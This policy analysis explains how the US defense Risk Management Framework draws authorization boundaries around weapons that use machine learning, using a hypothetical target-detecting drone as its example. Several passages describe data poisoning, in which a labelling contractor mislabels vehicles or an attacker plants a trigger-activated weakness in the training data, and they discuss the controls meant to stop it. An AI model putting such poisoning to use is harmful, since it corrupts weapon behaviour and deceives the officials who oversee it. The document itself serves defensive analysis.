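# The Risk Management Framework authorization boundary for weapon systems that use machine learning

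## How a weapon system is authorized and how its boundary is drawn

Before a US federal agency puts an information system into operation, a named senior official must explicitly accept the risk of running it. The authorization boundary defines which computers, software, people and procedures this cybersecurity decision covers. Anything outside the boundary is, in principle, someone else's responsibility.

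That decision is part of the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a process published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has gone by Department of War since September 2025, applies the RMF to its own systems, including weapons. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a separate document and involves no authorization decision.

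The authorization boundary is harder to draw for a weapon that uses machine learning. The behaviour of a drone that picks out vehicles with a trained model depends on the images collected and labelled to train it, the computers on which engineers trained it, and the accounts with access to both. None of these go into the field with the drone, and they usually lie outside the weapon's boundary. People disagree about whether they should be outside it, and most of the disagreement is about how the ordinary rules work.

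### Who signs, and what the signature means

Most of the rules are in two documents. The first is NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), or SP 800-37 Revision 2. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems, the legal category that includes weapons, only if the officials with authority over those systems approve. The Department of Defense (DoD) gave that approval for its own systems in the second document, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), or DoD Instruction 8510.01, which makes NIST's publications the authoritative guidelines for the department's RMF.

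The authorizing official signs the authorization. Under the 2022 instruction, this must be a government official with relevant expertise in the technology. A designated representative may take on most of the other work, but the official may not delegate the decision. NIST likewise allows outside providers to carry out every step of the framework except authorization, because accepting risk is an inherently federal responsibility.

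The signature means that the official judges the remaining risk acceptable, not that the system is secure. Weaknesses that the assessors found go into a "plan of action and milestones", a list of fixes with dates, and the system can run while its owner works through them. The official can grant an authorization to operate (ATO), grant one with conditions, allow an interim period for testing, or refuse. An ATO usually lasts for a fixed period, but the official may downgrade or revoke it at any time if the risk changes.

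DoD wants authorizing officials to come from the leadership of the organizations that own the mission, not only from information-technology offices, so that the person who weighs the security risk also answers for delays in delivering the weapon. This also gives the official a reason to sign, to avoid a delay. As a partial check, when a system's risk rates "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of the military department or agency must review the case and record agreement or disagreement before the official issues the ATO. For nuclear command, control and communications, the authorizing official is the commander of US Strategic Command.

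### The seven steps

The Department of Defense assigns each task in the process to a named role. The system owner, who is responsible for a system throughout its life, is the most common of these roles.

1. Prepare. The organization fills the roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and publishes a list of protections that its systems may share. Then the people behind the particular system work out its mission, its assets and the information it handles. Task P-11, in which the authorizing official determines the authorization boundary, falls in this step.
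2. Categorize. The system owner rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For national security systems the rules for this rating are in CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The authorizing official or a representative approves the rating.
3. Select. The owner chooses controls to match the rating and adjusts them to the system's risks. A control is a single security requirement from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. SI-7, for instance, concerns the integrity of software, firmware and information. The authorizing official or a representative approves the resulting security plan.
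4. Implement. The owner, together with whoever provides any shared controls, puts the controls in place and records where the result departs from the plan.
5. Assess. An assessor with a suitable degree of independence, whom the authorizing official or a representative selects, checks whether the controls work as intended. The assessor draws on developmental and operational test results and considers reusing earlier assessments.
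6. Authorize. The owner assembles the security plan, the assessment report and the plans of action. The authorizing official reads them, determines the risk and issues a decision document, which completes the package.
7. Monitor. The owner tracks changes to the system and its surroundings, assessors go on testing controls, and the authorizing official keeps the decision under review. Program managers oversee testing and review at least once a year.

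The steps do not have to be done strictly in numbered order. NIST lets assessors begin on a control as soon as it exists, and a bad finding can require a return to an earlier step. DoD wants programs to start the process when a system is conceived and to update it for any significant modification.

The order of these steps matters for machine learning because the official sets the boundary before anyone rates the system, chooses its controls or tests them. The people who do that later work start from whatever P-11 left inside the boundary. Anything outside can come back only as a risk that comes with a connection or as a protection that the system borrows, unless someone redraws the boundary. NIST expects organizations to revisit the boundary periodically during monitoring.

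DoD keeps much of the working detail outside both documents, in a website called the RMF Knowledge Service. The site holds DoD's definitions of the decision types, its account of what counts as a "significant" modification, and further guidance on authorizations. Entry requires a government-recognized digital certificate, so outsiders cannot read most of the instructions for applying the published rules.

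### Where the line goes

The standard definition of an authorization boundary is NIST's glossary entry for *system boundary*, which takes its wording from the vocabulary of the Committee on National Security Systems. The boundary contains all components of an information system that an authorizing official is to authorize for operation, and it "excludes separately authorized systems" to which that system connects. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes commercial cloud services, uses the same definition, so cloud providers and weapons programs mean the same thing by the term.

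Under this exclusion, a network that supplies a weapon's maps and software updates stays outside the weapon's boundary if another official has already granted the network its own ATO. This is true however much the weapon depends on the network, because dependence is not part of the definition.

The official who authorizes the weapon still gets some information about a network outside its boundary. The Department of Defense requires its organizations to share authorization information so that systems can connect across boundaries, and NIST expects organizations to consider the risks that each connection introduces. But the official then weighs only the connection, using documents someone else prepared, and does not assess the system at the other end.

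NIST gives considerations, but no formula, for deciding which components belong together. The main one is that the elements inside a boundary are generally under the same direct management, meaning budgetary, programmatic or operational authority and the accompanying accountability. Others are that the elements support the same mission, have similar operating characteristics and security requirements, handle similar kinds of information, or sit in the same environment. NIST adds that these considerations should not limit an organization's flexibility, so two programs with similar weapons could draw different boundaries and both follow the guidance.

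NIST warns that a boundary with too many elements makes risk management needlessly complex, while one with too few multiplies the number of systems that need separate management and may raise the organization's security costs. Both reasons are administrative. NIST calls drawing meaningful boundaries one of the most important risk management activities an organization carries out, but it does not argue at this point that a narrow boundary might leave out something an attacker could use. It also makes the authorizing official responsible for the use of outside systems, components and services. An official who signs for a weapon with a purchased part therefore answers for the choice to use that part, even if the supplier's factory is outside the boundary.

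Air Force documents also use "boundary" for the portfolio of systems that one official may authorize. An aircraft can therefore have its own boundary in NIST's sense, which defines what its authorization covers, and also fall within the boundary of the official who signs that authorization.

### The system, its enabling systems and its environment

The definition is based on a picture that NIST adapted from ISO 15288, an international engineering standard. The system is at the centre, and the authorization boundary runs around it. The system's elements can be machines, people or physical structures.

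NIST explicitly places "enabling systems" outside the authorization boundary. These support the system at some point during its life cycle. They may supply log-in services, networking or monitoring, or provide protections that the system relies on, and they need not be near where it operates. "Other systems", which exchange information with the system in operation or receive services from it, are also outside the boundary.

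The environment of operation is the setting where the system operates, and NIST lets an organization choose whether to include parts of it in the authorization. In NIST's example, if the organization includes the building, its locks, guards and perimeter fence go into the system's security plan, and an assessor checks them as part of the system. If the building's operator instead provides physical protection as a shared service to everyone inside, the building is out of scope and the system's plan only refers to the protection. The choice determines who has to examine the protections and which official signs off on them.

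NIST assigns the risks inside an enabling system to that system's own authorization boundary. This division is sensible as long as the enabling system has one, but a contractor's laboratory, or a computer that engineers used for six months and then switched off, may not have a boundary of its own.

### Controls that a system borrows

The building example involves a shared control. At the Select step, security staff designate each control as system-specific, common, or hybrid. A system-specific control is provided by the system itself. A common control is provided by another organization or system for several systems. A hybrid control is partly shared and partly provided by the system.

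Physical access control for a drone's ground-control station can be common, system-specific, or hybrid. It is common if an air base's fence and guards are enough, and system-specific if the station sits in a field and its crew has to secure it alone. It is hybrid if the base guards the gate while the crew decides who may enter the station.

Inheritance means counting a control as met because another system or organization provides it and has had it assessed. The inheriting system's plan refers to the provider's control, and the system's assessors need not test it again. NIST allows an authorizing official to authorize a set of common controls for others to inherit, and it also uses "authorization boundary" for the limits of that set. In the Department of Defense, the common control provider has duties alongside the system owner at nearly every step, from selecting controls to monitoring them.

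NIST advises agencies to maximize the use of common controls and of shared or cloud-based services, partly to reduce the number of authorizations. Under DoD's "reciprocity" policy, its organizations reuse one another's assessments to avoid paying twice for the same test. This saves money, since a weapons program gains little from inspecting a fence that someone inspected last year. But it also means that the official who authorizes the weapon relies on evidence from people who were assessing a different system and may have had different threats in mind.

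### What is particular to weapons

DoD's general cybersecurity policy, Instruction 8500.01 of 2014, classifies the computing inside weapons as platform information technology. The term covers hardware and software that is physically part of a special-purpose system, dedicated to it, or essential to its mission in real time. Examples include a fighter's mission computer and the control systems that run a base's power or water. The term sets apart equipment whose failure has physical effects and which administrators often cannot patch or scan as they would an office network.

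The Department of Defense's 2022 instruction does not define "weapon system" in its glossary, but it lists weapons systems, control systems and stand-alone systems among those that must receive a valid authorization before they begin operating, and then maintain it. A weapon therefore goes through the same seven steps as a payroll system, though with different controls and a different authorizing official. Items below the level of a system, such as a software component, need no authorization to operate (ATO) and go through a lighter process called Assess Only. DoD also tells programs to base a system's risk designation on the most severe threat to any one of its components.

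The services buy weapons in quantity, unlike most office systems. Type authorization lets one decision cover many identical copies. The program prepares a single package for a representative version, the official signs once, and each unit that receives a copy installs and runs it under the conditions that came with the decision. This avoids repeating the same assessment for hundreds of airframes in a fleet. However, any flaw in the representative version, whether in a circuit board or a trained model, is also in every copy.

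ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Interim Cybersecurity Guidance for Small UAS* describes an Army memo of 5 February 2026 on small drones. The memo covers aircraft of 55 pounds or less, except those that gather intelligence. Drone models on the Blue UAS Select list, which two defense agencies maintain, receive a "type-based authorization" but still need separate approval to connect to the department's network. Other drone models have to complete the full process.

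The memo also exempts drones from formal authorization if they run in a closed loop or on their own, have no link to Army networks, and meet other requirements. This appears looser than the department-wide instruction, which requires authorization for stand-alone systems. The exemption makes sense for the Army's stated concern, protecting the network from the drone, but it does little to address threats to the drone itself. A small drone that carries a target-recognition model and never connects to an Army network could fly without any official having signed off on its cybersecurity.

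### Whether the 2022 instruction still applies

DoD Instruction 8510.01 was still in force in early September 2026. The Department of War's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, showed it on 5 September with its original date of 19 July 2022 and no amendments. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, which tracks changes in this area of policy, lists no reissue in its entries up to 3 August.

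The department's new name has caused confusion. The Department of War chief information officer's *Library* web page lists the document as "DoWI 8510.01", which looks like a new instruction. But the page relabels other old instructions in the same way, including some that the official list still carries under their DoD numbers.

The other is the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase scheme that the Department of War (2025) announced on 24 September of that year. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, it "replaces the previous RMF". That claim was at best premature, since the instruction that establishes the RMF was still on the official list almost a year later.

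The vocabulary may nonetheless be shifting. *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, still requires authorizing officials to issue and maintain an ATO for software that the department rents as an online service. They must do so "in accordance with risk management processes", and the references do not include Instruction 8510.01.

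## Why training systems and data pipelines usually fall outside the boundary

A hypothetical weapon makes it easier to see what falls inside a boundary. One of the military services is buying a drone that weighs several hundred pounds, too heavy for the Army's looser rules on small aircraft. A trained model on board finds vehicles in the camera image and proposes them as targets to a human operator. The program office running the purchase has hired an aircraft maker to build the drone, while the service's own research laboratory trains the model.

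This example drone depends on eight elements, listed roughly in the order in which data passes through them.

| Element | What it does | Who owns it | Whose authorization covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived sensor imagery in a government store | Supplies the pictures from which the model learns | An intelligence agency | The agency's own ATO for the store |
| Labelling service | Its staff mark each vehicle in the pictures and name its type | A contractor | No DoD authorization; contract rules apply to the contractor's network |
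| Pretrained public model | Gives engineers a starting point that already recognizes common objects | The company that published it | None, because it is a file and not a system |
| Rented cloud training cluster | Runs the training | A cloud provider, which rents it to the laboratory | A provisional authorization for the provider's service, and the laboratory's ATO for its own use |
| Stored model versions | Keep every trained version, so that engineers can compare them or go back | The laboratory | The laboratory's ATO |
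| Test environment | Runs each candidate model on recorded and simulated flights | The service's test center | The test center's ATO |
| Ground station | Loads model updates and mission data onto the aircraft | The program office | The weapon's ATO |
| Computer on the aircraft | Runs the model in flight | The program office | The weapon's ATO |

The contractor labels images from the agency's archive, and the laboratory's engineers use them on the cluster to adjust the public model until it recognizes military vehicles. The engineers save each version, send the promising ones to the test center, and give their final choice to the program office, whose crews load it from the ground station.

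Common practice appears to place only the ground station and the aircraft's computer inside the weapon's boundary, but the other six elements still shape what the drone does. Someone at the labelling contractor could, for example, mark one kind of truck wrongly in a few thousand images, which security researchers call data poisoning. The drone could then misjudge that truck in flight, and the faulty model would reach the ground station as an ordinary update from the right laboratory.

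Two authorizations apply to the cloud cluster. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of DoD's shared computing, can issue a provisional authorization for a cloud provider's service, and the customer's own official can build on it. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a common misconception that a provisional authorization covers whatever mission a customer then pursues. An official also authorizes how people use the system and its data for a mission. The laboratory therefore needs an ATO for its own part of the cloud, including its accounts, scripts and images.

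The program office also chooses whether to put the ground station inside the boundary. The Department of Defense's *DoD Program Manager's Guidebook for Integrating the Cybersecurity Risk Management Framework* (2015) describes an imaginary unmanned bomber whose program office may authorize the aircraft separately from the ground systems, which might support several kinds of aircraft. The example drone's program office has instead put its aircraft and ground station into a single package.

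### The definition looks at operation and management

The deciding word in NIST's entry for *information system boundary* is "operation". Once a version of the model is on the aircraft, the drone would still fly and find vehicles as before if the laboratory switched off its cluster. The cluster is therefore an enabling system and stays outside the boundary.

The test of common management gives the same result. The first six elements of the example drone belong to six organizations, and the program office is not one of them. The program office cannot change who has an account at the labelling contractor or decide when the intelligence agency patches its archive.

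The way a system gets its security rating is another reason training systems usually fall outside the boundary. The Department of Defense has owners categorize a system by the information it analyzes, stores and relays. The drone's computer holds live video, mission orders and the trained model's numerical weights. It holds none of the training images, so the image archive does not count towards the drone's rating.

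Task P-13 of the Prepare step calls for the owner to understand every stage in the life of each type of information on the system. That includes the model's weights, whose early life took place on the training cluster. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) tells owners of AI systems to complete this task as early as possible, and it asks organizations to protect training data along with inputs and outputs. An authorizing official could use P-13 to demand a full account of how the weights were produced. That account would be useful, but P-13 does not change the boundary, and the official could still leave the cluster outside it.

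### Separately authorized systems drop out by rule

The authorization boundary excludes systems that are authorized separately, so it leaves out the imagery archive, the laboratory's systems and the test center. This is sensible because every program that drew on the archive would otherwise have to assess it again.

The rule does not justify leaving out the labelling service or the public model, because no official has authorized either of them. The labelling service falls outside because the program office does not manage it, and the public model falls outside because it enters the project as a file, without computers or staff. A diagram of the weapon's boundary would show both the archive and the labelling service as outside, although government assessors have examined the archive and have probably never examined the labelling service.

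Reviewing a weapon's connections does bring in some information about outside systems. In its AI guide, the Department of Defense asks organizations to look at an AI system's external connections, including the data streams it depends on, and to have a security agreement with each outside system that interacts with it. For the example drone, the program office would need an agreement with the laboratory, because the ground station fetches new versions from the laboratory's store. The labelling service exchanges files with the laboratory and never with the weapon, so an agreement about the weapon's own connections need not mention it. Whether the guide's phrase "dependencies of data streams" covers the labelling service depends on how an official reads it.

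### Training ends before the package exists

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, maps the RMF steps onto the phases of a major weapons purchase. Categorization starts in the first phase, while the department is still comparing possible solutions. Authorization starts with system development and runs into early production. Drawing the boundary is now part of the Prepare step, which comes before categorization.

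For the example drone, the official would set the authorization boundary before the laboratory began training the model and sign the authorization after training had finished. Assessors could visit the cluster in between, but they would have no reason to, because the weapon's assessment plan covers only what is inside the boundary. The AI guide likewise tells the data scientists and the cybersecurity team to add the model's test results to the authorization package "once training is finished". By then, the laboratory may have returned the rented machines and the provider may have cleared them for another customer. In that case, an assessor could read any logs the laboratory had kept but could not inspect the training environment.

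Actual programs may start even later than the chart suggests. Three of the five programs GAO reviewed began implementing the RMF only after their own service issued instructions, which the Army did five years after the department adopted the framework. One program chose all its controls before determining the risk category that was supposed to guide the choice. A program that uses machine learning and starts this late might finish its first models before anyone has thought about a boundary.

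Timing is a weaker reason to exclude the training cluster when a model keeps changing. Under the AI guide, AI systems are expected to change during operations, through updated training data or new models, and organizations should define the conditions for retraining before they field a system. If the laboratory sent the drone a new version every month, its cluster would stay in use throughout the weapon's service, so timing would no longer be a reason to leave it out. The other reasons would still apply.

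### Owners, budgets and officials differ

Even a weapon without machine learning can depend on information from many organizations. The bomber in the 2015 guidebook uses intelligence, weather reports, supply data, personnel data and air tasking orders, and the Department of Defense lists a separate owner for each. The program manager must ask each owner how much protection its information needs. The mission's owner may not own all the systems that carry out the mission. Training data adds more owners, some of whom have their own reasons to guard it. In Carroll's hypothetical case, a commercial AI drone swarm takes in raw intelligence, and the agencies that collected it worry about their sources and methods. Such an agency is unlikely to let a weapon's authorizing official rule on the security of its archive.

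Funding is divided the same way. The program office has a budget for the drone, but if it wanted new monitoring on the laboratory's cluster, it would have to pay for work on a system that other programs also use or persuade the laboratory to pay.

The officials are also different people with different expertise. One who knows flight controls and radio links may know little about cloud accounts and data stores. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC) acquires and manages many of the service's systems. Its process document, *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, applies to systems within the portfolios of the center's own officials. A laboratory elsewhere in the service may have a different official. Officials are also scarce, which makes them reluctant to take on another official's systems.

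NIST warns generally against oversized boundaries, and the guidebook adds that the more a boundary contains, the more often a change that affects risk forces the program to update its authorization package. The AI guide recommends storing models in a secure catalogue where other teams can find them and adapt them for other missions, and such a catalogue may well serve a dozen programs. If the example drone's boundary included it, a change requested by another program could force an update to the drone's package. This is a good reason to keep shared systems outside the boundary, but it applies much less to a data set or labelling contract that exists only for this drone.

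Several of these causes come from how the example divides the work. If the program office ran its own training cluster, paid for it, and used it only for the drone, the cluster would share direct management and a mission with the weapon. NIST's flexible guidance would then allow the official to include it in the boundary. Leaving it out would also follow the guidance, because the cluster would still be an enabling system by function.

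### Contractor networks follow other rules

The labelling contractor works on its own computers, which it also uses for other customers. The RMF covers systems that operate within a DoD organization or on its behalf. A company that receives images, labels them on its own network and sends them back is more like a supplier. For unclassified but nonpublic information, the AI guide refers to a separate instruction on the security of non-DoD systems. Defense contracts also include a standard clause that requires contractors to protect certain information about the system they are developing and to report cyber incidents. A newer program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, certifies the companies' own networks. No authorizing official authorizes the company's network under any of these rules.

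These rules mainly protect information from leaking. A labelling firm might follow every secrecy rule while a careless or bribed employee mislabelled a whole class of vehicles. The weapon's authorizing official would care more about whether the labels were right than whether the images stayed secret.

### Contracts often say little

The government can require more of a contractor than the standard rules do if it writes the requirement into the contract. GAO reviewed how well five major programs (a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile) did this for the weapons themselves in initial contracts awarded in 2015 or 2016. Three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements at award. GAO could not judge whether the other two had complete requirements, because one kept them in a classified document and the other covered only a limited first phase.

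One of the programs had a cybersecurity strategy that gave its RMF category and described how it would select controls. None of this appeared in the contract's statement of work, specification or list of deliverables. So the program had started its authorization paperwork, but the contractor had no matching obligation.

Three of the contracts gained cybersecurity requirements later, by modification. One modification was detailed, but the other two contained generic statements that the system should be consistent with DoD cybersecurity policies. Contractors told GAO that requests for proposals commonly contain lines such as "be cyber resilient" or "comply with RMF", which do not specify what to build. The same programs wrote precise requirements on other subjects. One contract set out how much vibration the system had to withstand in transport, with separate figures for jet and propeller aircraft,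 and also covered dust, sand and fungus. GAO found no description in any of the five contracts, at the time of award, of how the government would verify the cybersecurity requirements.

If the example drone's program office decided two years in that it wanted assessors to visit the labelling contractor, but the contract gave it no right to send them, it would have to negotiate a change. GAO notes that such changes can entitle the contractor to more time and money. Leaving the contractor outside the boundary costs nothing extra, so the office would probably do that even if everyone agreed that a visit would be worthwhile.

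GAO chose the five programs to cover different services and types of weapon, not as a random sample. The contracts came after DoD adopted the RMF in 2014 but before the services had written detailed instructions for it. The audit examined requirements for the weapon and did not look at training data or development computers. It therefore supports the modest inference that programs that omitted cybersecurity requirements for a missile itself would probably not have written any for the company that labelled its training images.

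Contracting rules and guidance have improved slowly since then. The department's 2022 instruction requires contracts to include specific requirements for the RMF. GAO had found that only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity into contracts, and it recommended that the others produce some. The Army did so in March 2022. The Navy told GAO in May 2026 that it expected to finish its instruction, and to ensure that the Marine Corps had guidance, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

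### Outside does not mean unauthorized

The development side falls outside the weapon's boundary, but DoD authorization policy still covers it. *DoDI 8510.01* (2014), the earlier edition of the current instruction, explicitly covered information technology that supports research, development, test and evaluation, as well as DoD-controlled technology that a contractor operates. The 2015 guidebook classed equipment for weapons research and development as platform information technology, the same class as a fighter's mission computer. The 2022 edition of the instruction is less explicit, but it covers all DoD systems, however the department acquires them.

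The Department of Defense's AI guide removes most of the doubt about whether training systems need authorization. The department writes there that organizations need an authorized environment for turning algorithms into trained models, with controls on what enters it and what moves between environments. The guide also places the systems and cloud environments that people use to develop AI models for DoD under Instruction 8510.01. On this reading, an official has to authorize even a rented cluster before the laboratory can start using it.

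Four of the six elements outside the example drone's boundary should therefore have their own authorizations: the imagery archive, the cluster, the model store and the test environment. The labelling service probably has none, and the public model cannot have one. Even where authorizations exist, they may not cover the elements' use in developing a weapon. The laboratory's official, for example, accepted the risk of running a research cluster for the laboratory's purposes, but the signature alone does not establish whether that official considered a weapon that would act on the results.

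The policy is also flexible and, in places, unclear. The guide describes its content as tailoring guidance and best practices, lets DoD organizations choose how to implement the requirements, and does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation. The binding requirement comes from the instruction. The scope of the guide's phrase about environments for developing models "for use in DoD" is unclear. Read literally, it would cover even the company that published the public model without knowing that a weapons laboratory would download it, which probably no one intends. A harder case would arise if the aircraft maker had trained the vehicle detector with its own money, in its own cloud account, and sold the drone as a finished product. The guide applies to AI systems that contractors operate on DoD's behalf, and the company could say that it was developing a product for sale. The cluster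 and the model store might then have no DoD authorization either, leaving only the archive and the test environment with one.

### How much of this outsiders can check

Published policy directly supports four reasons why training systems and data pipelines usually fall outside the boundary: the definition of the boundary, the exclusion of separately authorized systems, the order of the framework's steps, and the separate treatment of contractor networks. The 2015 guidebook adds an official worked example, but its bomber is fictional, has no machine learning, and uses no recognizable training data.

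There is much less evidence about what programs do. A weapon's boundary diagram is part of its security documentation, which programs do not publish. The Air Force center's process document refers readers to the restricted RMF Knowledge Service even for the definition of each official's portfolio. Published estimates of how long authorizations take differ because they use different start and end points. Carroll searched both public and government-internal repositories and found no baseline data on these times, either overall or by stage. Carroll therefore based the analysis on a hypothetical drone swarm, supported by documents and practitioners' accounts. Information about what each program included in its boundary is probably even harder to find.

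GAO's audit is the closest thing to direct observation, but it also has gaps. Because of the pandemic, the auditors cut back their work to avoid depending on classified sources, where a weapons program would probably describe its weak points. They studied contracts and did not address whether any of the five programs used a trained model.

The claim that training systems usually fall outside the boundary is therefore an inference. The rules and incentives point that way, and the official example is consistent with it. Some programs may well draw a wider boundary, as NIST allows, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Outsiders also can't tell how often the requirement to authorize development environments is met, because DoD has not published how many of its training clusters hold a current ATO.

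## The official approach of authorizing the host system and assessing the model as a component

The Department of Defense keeps the usual authorization boundary. An official authorizes the system that runs the model, and a security team assesses the model as one part of that system. The department's AI guide explains how to do this. Its first version appeared in July 2024, and the second, dated 14 July 2025, added lists of controls for assessing the models themselves.

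### The host needs an ATO and the model does not

The guide separates an AI system into a model and an "infrastructure layer", the host system of hardware, operating software and network on which the model runs. The host supplies computing power and monitors for attacks, and the department compares it to a "security wrapper" around the model. Only the host needs an ATO, and the model is a component inside the host's authorization boundary.

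This follows from a rule in Department of Defense Instruction 8510.01 that exempts technology below the level of a system. The instruction lists components, hardware, software and external services as examples and does not mention machine learning. The AI guide extends the rule to models. A model must still go through the Assess and Incorporate variant of Assess Only, and the program must put the results into the host's authorization package. The detailed instructions for Assess and Incorporate are on the restricted Knowledge Service.

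The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) gives public examples of how one service sorts its technology. Commercial, government-made and open-source applications go through Assess Only. A radio that the National Security Agency has certified can enter an authorized network through that network's change-management process, with a change request in the department's authorization database. But an application complex enough to need special management oversight counts as "major" and needs its own ATO.

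The Army memo does not mention models. The example drone's vehicle detector is a file that does nothing until the aircraft's computer runs it, so it fits best with the ordinary applications. A large language model that thousands of staff query, with its own accounts and stored documents, looks more like a major application, and the software around it would probably need an ATO.

### From training to signature

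The guide contains a "notional" authorization process, an illustration that programs need not copy exactly. Together with the guide's advice on developing models, it would run roughly like this for the example drone:

1. The service states its need for the drone, and the program office starts the full RMF process for the aircraft and ground station.
2. Meanwhile, the laboratory develops the model using the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance from the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer. A cybersecurity team begins the Assess Only work alongside.
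3. The team selects controls and assesses the algorithm and its data against them. The guide's examples include integrity checks (SI-7), code review (SA-11(1)) and agreements that suppliers will report problems (SR-8).
4. The team scans the host and any application software that supports the model. If the scans find serious flaws, administrators fix them and data scientists retest the model, in case a fix has made it work less well.
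5. Testers check that the model's performance falls within accepted limits. They follow the department's separate policy on test and evaluation.
6. The program office adds the model's evidence to the weapon's package, with a recommendation on how to categorize the model.
7. A security control assessor reviews the combined package and passes it to the authorizing official, who decides.

If the program cannot fix a serious flaw before deployment, the official can refuse authorization or accept the risk. Accepting it requires a written justification in the plan of action and milestones.

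The guide also has a short entry for weapon systems, including autonomous vehicles. The program must take the weapon through the ordinary RMF process and follow DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It should also consult the department's security requirements for control systems, because the department classes weapons as control systems. The program then takes the model through Assess Only and adds the evidence to the host's package.

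The guide's entries for weapons and ordinary on-site servers are almost the same, apart from the control-system requirements and the autonomy directive. The weapon entry doesn't cover where a weapon's model or training data came from, so a program has to use the guide's general advice for that.

### What goes into the package

The guide's requests for evidence about the model are scattered over several sections. For the example drone, they might produce the following.

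| Evidence | What it could contain for the example drone | Who would probably supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition source and documents | Where the pretrained public model came from, and the labelling contract | Laboratory |
| Training background | The images, labels and computers that produced this version | Laboratory |
| Scan results | Known flaws in the model's code and supporting software | Cybersecurity team |
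| Cybersecurity test results | What happened when testers attacked the system | Test center |
| Software bill of materials | A list of the software components delivered with the model | Laboratory |
| Change-management records | Who changed the model, when, and with whose approval | Laboratory |
| Results of testing and validating the model | How often it recognizes each type of vehicle | Test center |

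The department does not define "training background", so one laboratory might send a record of every image and the person who labelled it, while another might send a paragraph naming the data set. The guide recommends documents on the origins and reliability of data but sets no minimum. The department concedes that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to which criteria are sufficient. It advises data scientists to agree with the authorizing official on what each checkpoint must establish before a model can move on.

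An official who knows what to ask could therefore learn a lot about how the model was developed, but one who doesn't could accept very little documentation and still follow the guide. The list also omits an obvious item, the training cluster's own authorization package. The department wants models trained in an authorized environment, but it never tells the program office in the guide to give the weapon's authorizing official proof of that authorization.

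### How the guide divides the controls

An appendix to the guide lists suggested controls for the acquisition, development, deployment and monitoring stages. Separate columns mark which controls apply to the host and which apply to the model, and many apply to both.

The acquisition list has 15 entries, of which six apply only to the model, three only to the host, and six to both. Provenance (SR-4), which covers records of where something came from, applies only to the model. SR-6(1), which covers testing and analysis of the supply chain, applies only to the host. The example drone's program office would therefore find a suggestion to document where the labelled images came from, but none to have the labelling contractor's work tested under SR-6(1).

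The development list is much longer, with about 200 entries. Controls on physical access to the building apply only to the host. Both columns include change control (CM-3), integrity checks and system monitoring. Only the model column contains SA-8, a control on security engineering principles, and its 33 enhancements.

Some entries in the model column, such as personnel screening, cannot apply to the model file itself, only to the people and computers that produce it. The department accepts that a model will inherit some protections from its infrastructure, and wants its developers to check which ones they "actually" get. This raises the question of what inherited controls leave unassessed.

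The appendix also describes poisoning, in which an attacker gains access to the training environment and adds data, alters existing images or their labels, or tampers with the learning process or the model itself. The department warns that the resulting weakness may be hard to detect and may stay inactive until an input contains a trigger. Poisoned data can also arrive through a supplier, such as the labelling contractor.

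The recommended defences are configuration control, identification and cryptographic protection in the training environment, and monitoring to confirm that training uses the right data. Almost all of this has to happen on the laboratory's cluster, so under the department's approach the main protection against poisoning depends on someone else's authorization.

### Controls on developers that the lists omit

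Neither the acquisition list nor the development list includes SA-3, SA-10 or SA-15, three controls in NIST's catalogue that deal with how people build a system:

- SA-3 requires an organization to build security into a defined development life cycle, with named roles.
- SA-10 requires the developer to manage changes during development, protect their integrity, and make only approved ones.
- SA-15 requires the developer to follow a documented process that covers its tools and how it has configured them.

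SA-10 is the most surprising omission. A developer who followed it would have a record of who approved each change that matters for a model, such as a new batch of labels or a different starting model. CM-3 is similar and is on the development list, but it addresses the organization that runs the system, so a program office could apply it to its own drone without placing any duty on the company that labels the images.

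The omission may matter less than it seems. The guide describes its lists as a starting point, and a weapon's baseline comes from CNSSI 1253, which probably restores some or all of the three controls. The lists also include SA-4(3), which lets a buyer ask how a developer works, and the department tells model developers to follow a modern software process that includes security tests.

Still, the appendix is where a busy security team would look to learn what is special about AI. A team that worked only from these lists would apply 34 entries on engineering principles to the model and none that requires its developer to control changes. The deployment list similarly omits SI-7 and CM-3, although crews load new versions of the model during deployment. The host's ordinary baseline should fill that gap, since the host goes through the full process.

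### When a new model needs a new authorization

Under the guide, adding a model to an authorized system will "typically" not require a new authorization. The cybersecurity team must still check that the model will not introduce unacceptable risk, and should scan for vulnerabilities each time it adds a model. The new model's evidence is added to the package. If the system's risk posture changes, the system should need a new authorization, and the authorizing official makes the final decision.

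The department does not explain what counts as a change in risk posture for a model. Suppose the example drone's laboratory retrains the detector every month on fresh images from the same archive, labelled by the same contractor. An official could reasonably treat each version as routine. If the laboratory switched to another contractor or another public model, an attacker's route to the weapon would change, although the aircraft's hardware and network links would stay the same. A team that thinks of risk posture in terms of open ports and unpatched software might not report the switch to the official.

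The guide's rule on reauthorization refers to "adding models" and doesn't explicitly mention retrained versions. It is probably meant to cover both, since the same section gives the guide's advice on retraining. The Department of Defense leaves the details to the program and its official.

A model that kept learning after deployment would be harder to handle, because the version on the aircraft would soon differ from the one the team assessed. The department lists continued training after deployment as a threat and treats when to stop learning as an operational risk decision, but the guide does not forbid continued learning. An official could limit the problem by authorizing the drone only for models that the laboratory has frozen, since the instruction already allows an ATO with conditions.

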